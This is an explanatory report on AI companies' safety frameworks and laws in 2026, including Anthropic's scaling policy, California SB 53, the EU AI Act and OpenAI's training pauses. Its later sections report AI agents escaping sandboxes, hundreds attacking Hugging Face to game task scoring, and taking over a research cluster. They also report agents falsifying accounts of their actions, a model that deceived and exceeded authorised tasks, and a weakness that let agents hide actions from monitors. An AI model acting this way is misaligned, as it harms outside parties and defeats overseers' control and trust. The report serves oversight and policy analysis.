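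The appendix does not cover the situation that most worries Anthropic, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, or when it cannot tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause. Any company is free to pause, so this statement is not a commitment that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

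### What version 3 added

The first addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and may change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it is failing to meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example from February 2026, when the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such flaws. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed it, and in October the company judged that it had met the goal almost three months early.

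Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the report only if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, also agree.

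These reports are much more informative than a statement that a model is at ASL-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes numbered claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment (dangerous goals that Anthropic's tests have missed) is very unlikely. It then lists ways the company might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic must get an external review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete text and may publish criticism, including of the redactions. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can also request a review at other times. At least 200 employees receive the full report, so many people inside the company could criticize a misleading public version.

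None of the new measures has to come before a training run. A Risk Report covers models that were in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic does not have to publish one before it starts training the next model. The officer responsible for the policy still approves "relevant" development decisions, which may well include training runs, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish those approvals.

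### Whether a lone pause makes anyone safer

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

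Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers. He replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. He thought it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

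Karnofsky is right that the policy was never irrevocable. But in version 1.0, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. A footnote in version 2.0 came closer to his description, since it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The impression of a binding promise also came from Anthropic itself. Around the British AI summit in 2023, Anthropic explained the policy as a rule that it would not deploy a system with certain dangerous capabilities, or train more powerful ones, until safeguards were in place.

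The footnote weakens the case for the rewrite. It already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival appeared, provided Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk, so Anthropic did not need to abandon the general promise before that happened. Version 3 omits the promise whether or not such a rival exists.

Critics also object that a promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing is hard. In 2023 Anthropic's models were well below the danger level, so the promise barely constrained it. It withdrew the promise just as it was struggling to show that its models were below the next threshold. Other companies, employees and governments therefore have less reason to rely on Anthropic's future promises. The objection is serious even if Anthropic is right that a lone pause would do harm, because the company could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors.

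An advantage of conditional promises is that they can make pausing the better choice for both developers. In the earlier example, each developer does better by continuing to train, whatever the other does. If each promises to pause only as long as the other does, neither can gain by resuming while the other stays paused. But each must be able to see what the other is doing. If both wait for proof that the other has paused, both may keep training.

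Anthropic has both paused and postponed training since it dropped the promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic later postponed pretraining. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that no incident caused this delay. He said the company would extend it if its security was not satisfactory by January.

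So Anthropic was still willing to stop after the change of policy, but outsiders could no longer predict when it would. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but version 1.0 of the policy would have required a pause merely because the security for one model was late.

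### Similar exemptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area of risk if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

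OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix when a company does not know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's normal requirements stay in place in that case, while Anthropic is free to continue because its promises to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Developers usually lack this information, since they keep their unreleased models and security measures secret from each other. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the clause's conditions, and its framework puts few restrictions on training.

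Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they benefit society much less if only one developer adopts them. It added that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not say how many other developers would have to do so, or promise to announce a decision to hold back.

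### Who can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anyone can compare two versions of these policies, and Anthropic makes this easy by publishing its old versions and a list of changes. It is much harder to judge whether Anthropic has applied a threshold fairly, and its threshold for automated AI research is an example.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to speed up progress further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. For example, if computing and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, they combine for a 9-fold improvement, and a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in the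 same time.

Anthropic changed this definition on 8 July 2026 to make clear that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The August Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

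The two sides were arguing over a small gap between the estimated speed-up and the threshold of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the threshold had not been crossed by July. METR's broader *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, found progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With a range that wide, measurement cannot settle whether the true figure is above or below two, so somebody has to make a judgement.

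Outsiders cannot repeat that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on a few people with access.

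On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Anthropic did not say which models it meant or when it expected them. The first promise in the appendix also applies if Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, so it may already be relevant. But the leading developers are only months apart and their safeguards are hard to compare, so Anthropic may well lack the evidence about its competitors that the first two promises require. It could then cross the most serious threshold in its policy without having promised to delay anything.

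## California and European rules that make published safety promises enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks criticism but no legal penalty. California and the European Union have partly changed this by having large developers write safety frameworks and holding them to what they wrote. Companies can revise their tests as models change, which suits a field where detailed rules would soon be out of date. But companies also decide most of what their frameworks contain, so they can limit their legal obligations by promising less.

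### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including the compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

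The framework must describe how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades its developer's oversight. The company must publish the framework and comply with it.

SB 53 requires a company to review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, though the law does not define "extensively". It does not require a review before a training run, even though it covers a company as soon as the company begins training with the intention of using enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A company could add a review before training to its framework, and skipping that review would then be illegal.

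A company can also remove promises without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give its reasons. It could withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in 2026, without breaking this law.

SB 53 also requires reports on particular models and events.

| Report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model, with a summary of the risk assessments and of the part outside evaluators played | No later than deployment | The public |
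| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The same office |
| Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

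The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, provided it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

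SB 53's whistleblower protections cover the period before a training run better than the rest of the law does. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development, an employee could report plans for a dangerous training run. The company may not retaliate, and a large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

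Only California's attorney general can seek penalties against a company that breaks the publishing and reporting rules or its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, so the publicity of a court case may deter it more than the fine.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the model down fully. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

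### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will.

This duty to notify is the closest either law comes to a requirement before a training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day and pass the European threshold on the third day. But the developer would have planned the computing in advance, so it would have known much earlier that the model would pass the threshold. If the two weeks start when the developer settles on that plan, the Commission may hear of the run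 before it begins. The developer does not have to wait for permission or show that anyone has reviewed the risks.

Developers of these models must also evaluate them, secure them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework and assess risks throughout a model's life. They run quick evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by training compute or stage of development, and make a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They also agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable.

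The Code can therefore apply during a training run, and its condition for continuing development resembles the Seoul pledge not to develop a model that is too dangerous. But the company chooses the trigger points and judges what is acceptable. Signatories must normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

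Signing the code of practice is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code. The Act still binds Meta, which must demonstrate compliance in another way.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and restrict a model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that would be $600 million.

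The Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff to do this work, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing and test results.

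### OpenAI's single framework for both laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its separate framework under the European Code. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both laws' terms and includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's report on a model is a "transparency report" in California and a "model report" in Europe. In the EU, an Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance, and its board oversees the risks.

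The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of these except manipulation. A model reaches the second cyber tier if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the third tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", so they are a weak basis for enforcement.

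OpenAI promises less than the Code asks for on when to assess risk. It writes that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" and that it "may from time to time" run quick evaluations. Its examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, neither of which it ties to an amount of training. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, but it does not say it would stop developing the model. It also says only that it "may" seek outside evaluation.

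OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document, partly for practices that go beyond the law. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its designated framework, and OpenAI has designated the new document. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may fall outside that rule and so be harder to enforce. SB 53 would still forbid OpenAI from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

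### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, before OpenAI published the combined framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for a model with that rating, to prevent it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

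OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI conceded it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

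OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it meant by the rule, but it clarified the rule in the safety report released with the model, after it had decided on the release. If companies can settle ambiguities in their own favour at that point, their frameworks will constrain them very little. Strict enforcement, however, gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that a breach would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires companies to choose their own plan and be honest about following it.

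### Escapes during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The hack did not trigger SB 53's reporting rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and no billion-dollar loss, so the rules could have covered it only as deception that increased catastrophic risk.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Calvin welcomed the request, noting that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The change would add monitoring during a training run but no review before it. The Next Web doubted that the legislature had time to act before its session ended.

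Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that they set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state register of auditors. This could help outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework, but auditors can only hold a company to duties it already has.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under California's general unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the July hack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.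 These self-reported losses of control do not amount to 80 confirmed attacks.

OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order to change its practices. Such an order could govern how OpenAI trains and tests its models, whereas a company that breaks its framework under SB 53 faces only a fine.

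On 29 August the European Commission sent leading developers its first formal requests for information, covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

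In early November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her staff had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Both companies replied on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information, and neither company immediately commented.

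Any such case will depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think the exemption puts these incidents outside the Commission's authority. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read it more narrowly, saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which obliges developers to assess and reduce risks that stem from development. A company could hardly do that if it considered only what happens after release.

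Under the official's reading, the Commission could punish a developer for poor containment after a model escaped, but could not require better containment beforehand. It would have to rely on the threat of a fine to get the developer to check in advance.

### New York and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. OpenAI has supported this law and a similar one in Illinois, and The Next Web describes both as stronger than California's. Developers still will not need New York's approval to start a training run.

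Congress has not passed a comparable law. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day, so the penalty for a breach lasting more than four days could exceed California's maximum. Other lawmakers have proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants mandatory national standards with a mechanism for pausing, and expects Congress to act in early 2027. Federal law could preempt SB 53, so a weak national law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

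## OpenAI's halted training runs of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice voluntarily paused training of its most capable models, and it cancelled the release of another model. Whether its safety commitments caused the pauses depends on what OpenAI knew each time and what its rules required.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers three kinds of AI ability that could lead to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a kind of danger with no real precedent.

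In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can by itself exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

A model rated High needs safeguards before release and security controls during development, while one rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models, so the framework required it to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

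The Critical rule takes effect when a model under development reaches the threshold, so it can interrupt training. It does not require OpenAI to review a run before the run starts.

### A persistent model and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's first halt of the summer stopped staff from using a model but did not affect training. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture that spring. During a limited trial inside the company, it often kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but it got out of its sandbox and published them on a public website.

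OpenAI's tests before the trial had not caught this behaviour. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post.

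On the day the post appeared, OpenAI's investigators linked a much more serious incident to the company's own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May and June, when the company began RL runs on several research models it did not intend to release. In July, OpenAI tested one of these models, along with other models, on a set of difficult hacking exercises. It ran many agents (copies of a model that each work on a task with software tools) and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet.

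The agents got around both restrictions. From 10 July they used login details they had found online to break into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running them on these tests. It later estimated that its improved monitors would have alerted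 the security team more than a day before the break-in.

The tasks were another problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. A reviewer could have asked beforehand whether the monitors were on and whether the tasks had solutions, without having to forecast the model's abilities.

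### Astra and the first pause in training

After discovering the attack, OpenAI locked down the research model's weights. It also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

A second problem arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had played no part in the attack. The finding came from internal tests and expert assessments, so in this case OpenAI's process for measuring capabilities gave a warning before anything went wrong.

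OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. The framework requires a complete halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI did not explain the discrepancy in its announcement. It may have considered its new requirements to be that specification, or it may have thought the rule did not apply while the finding was provisional.

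On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause had already ended, and OpenAI did not give its dates. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold, as were many of the training and testing jobs involving Astra. Smaller-scale training continued, partly to gather evidence on the models' behaviour before the large run went ahead. OpenAI did not mention stopping any pretraining.

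On 26 August, OpenAI said its largest run was still on hold. The run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. The hold lasted at least ten days, and at most about six weeks if it began as soon as the company discovered the attack. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a test modelled on the July attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test after the attack it imitates, so a model could pass it and still misbehave in a way nobody has seen yet.

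OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

### The second pause and the cancelled release

On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

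This time OpenAI had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either the company did not rate this alert as one of the most serious, or its staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

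During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. In some cases they succeeded by exploiting flaws the company had not known about, which it fixed before continuing. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this on 23 October.

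OpenAI stopped research on its next models but continued to sell the ones it had already trained. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the incident.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

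OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests on the trained model. The decision came during the second pause, but Astra was not one of the paused models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

### What outsiders could confirm

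The most detailed outside account of the July attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice, and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The three investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

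The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks they could not solve. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and took part anyway.

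OpenAI chose which dates and questions the investigation covered. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's response and its planned repairs. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped in May, or whether it was safe to restart in August. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they described these agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified some details of their own actions.

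OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, of which it used about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its editing decisions. Any investigator will face this pressure if the company can decline to invite it again. METR stands by its findings.

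The dates of the training pauses and the list of what stopped come from OpenAI alone. A White House official did confirm to Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The repairs also lacked outside confirmation. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had already resumed three weeks earlier. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its largest RL run.

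### Whether commitments or accidents stopped the training

Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI's commitments worked. The company had defined the Critical threshold more than a year earlier, and when its tests suggested that a model might have reached it, the company restricted work on that model before it had caused any known harm. Axios noted that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber risks.

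The pauses also burdened OpenAI, which moved staff to security and safety work and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the monitored models used. But OpenAI has not published a figure for the cost of the pauses, and Astra still came out the month after the company raised the alarm about it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, and doesn't require a fixed delay. Days earlier, Anthropic had said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI was therefore willing to slow down while its closest rival continued, at least for a few weeks.

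The commitments explain the general pauses in training less well. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, and the September pause followed directly from another agent's escape. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July attack, and the tests that give warning of a Critical capability did not prevent it from attacking another company. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Its call for safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run came only on 28 September, after both accidents.

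The September incident also weakens the idea that a review beforehand would have been enough. OpenAI had already written down why it thought training was safe, and one of its main assumptions was false. The document still helped OpenAI see which assumption had failed and what it had to repair. But reviewers who rely on the same mistaken description of the network as the engineers will approve the run.

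OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the company had a reason to stop that was unrelated to its framework.

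Security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, objects to what he sees as OpenAI's starting point, that reinforcement learning must continue while the company tries to minimize incidents. He thinks a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it will not interfere with anyone else's systems. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

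The hold on the largest RL run came closest to a review before training. OpenAI delayed the run, studied its models' behavior in smaller runs, and went ahead once it considered its new requirements met. This resembles the independent review before training that OpenAI said in 2023 might become important. But the company did not say what result would have kept the run on hold, and it has not named any independent reviewer who approved the restart.

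## OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning

On 28 September 2026, while training of its most capable models was on hold, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should have to show before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. It wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used to argue that a machine or plant is safe enough to operate.

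### How a safety case works

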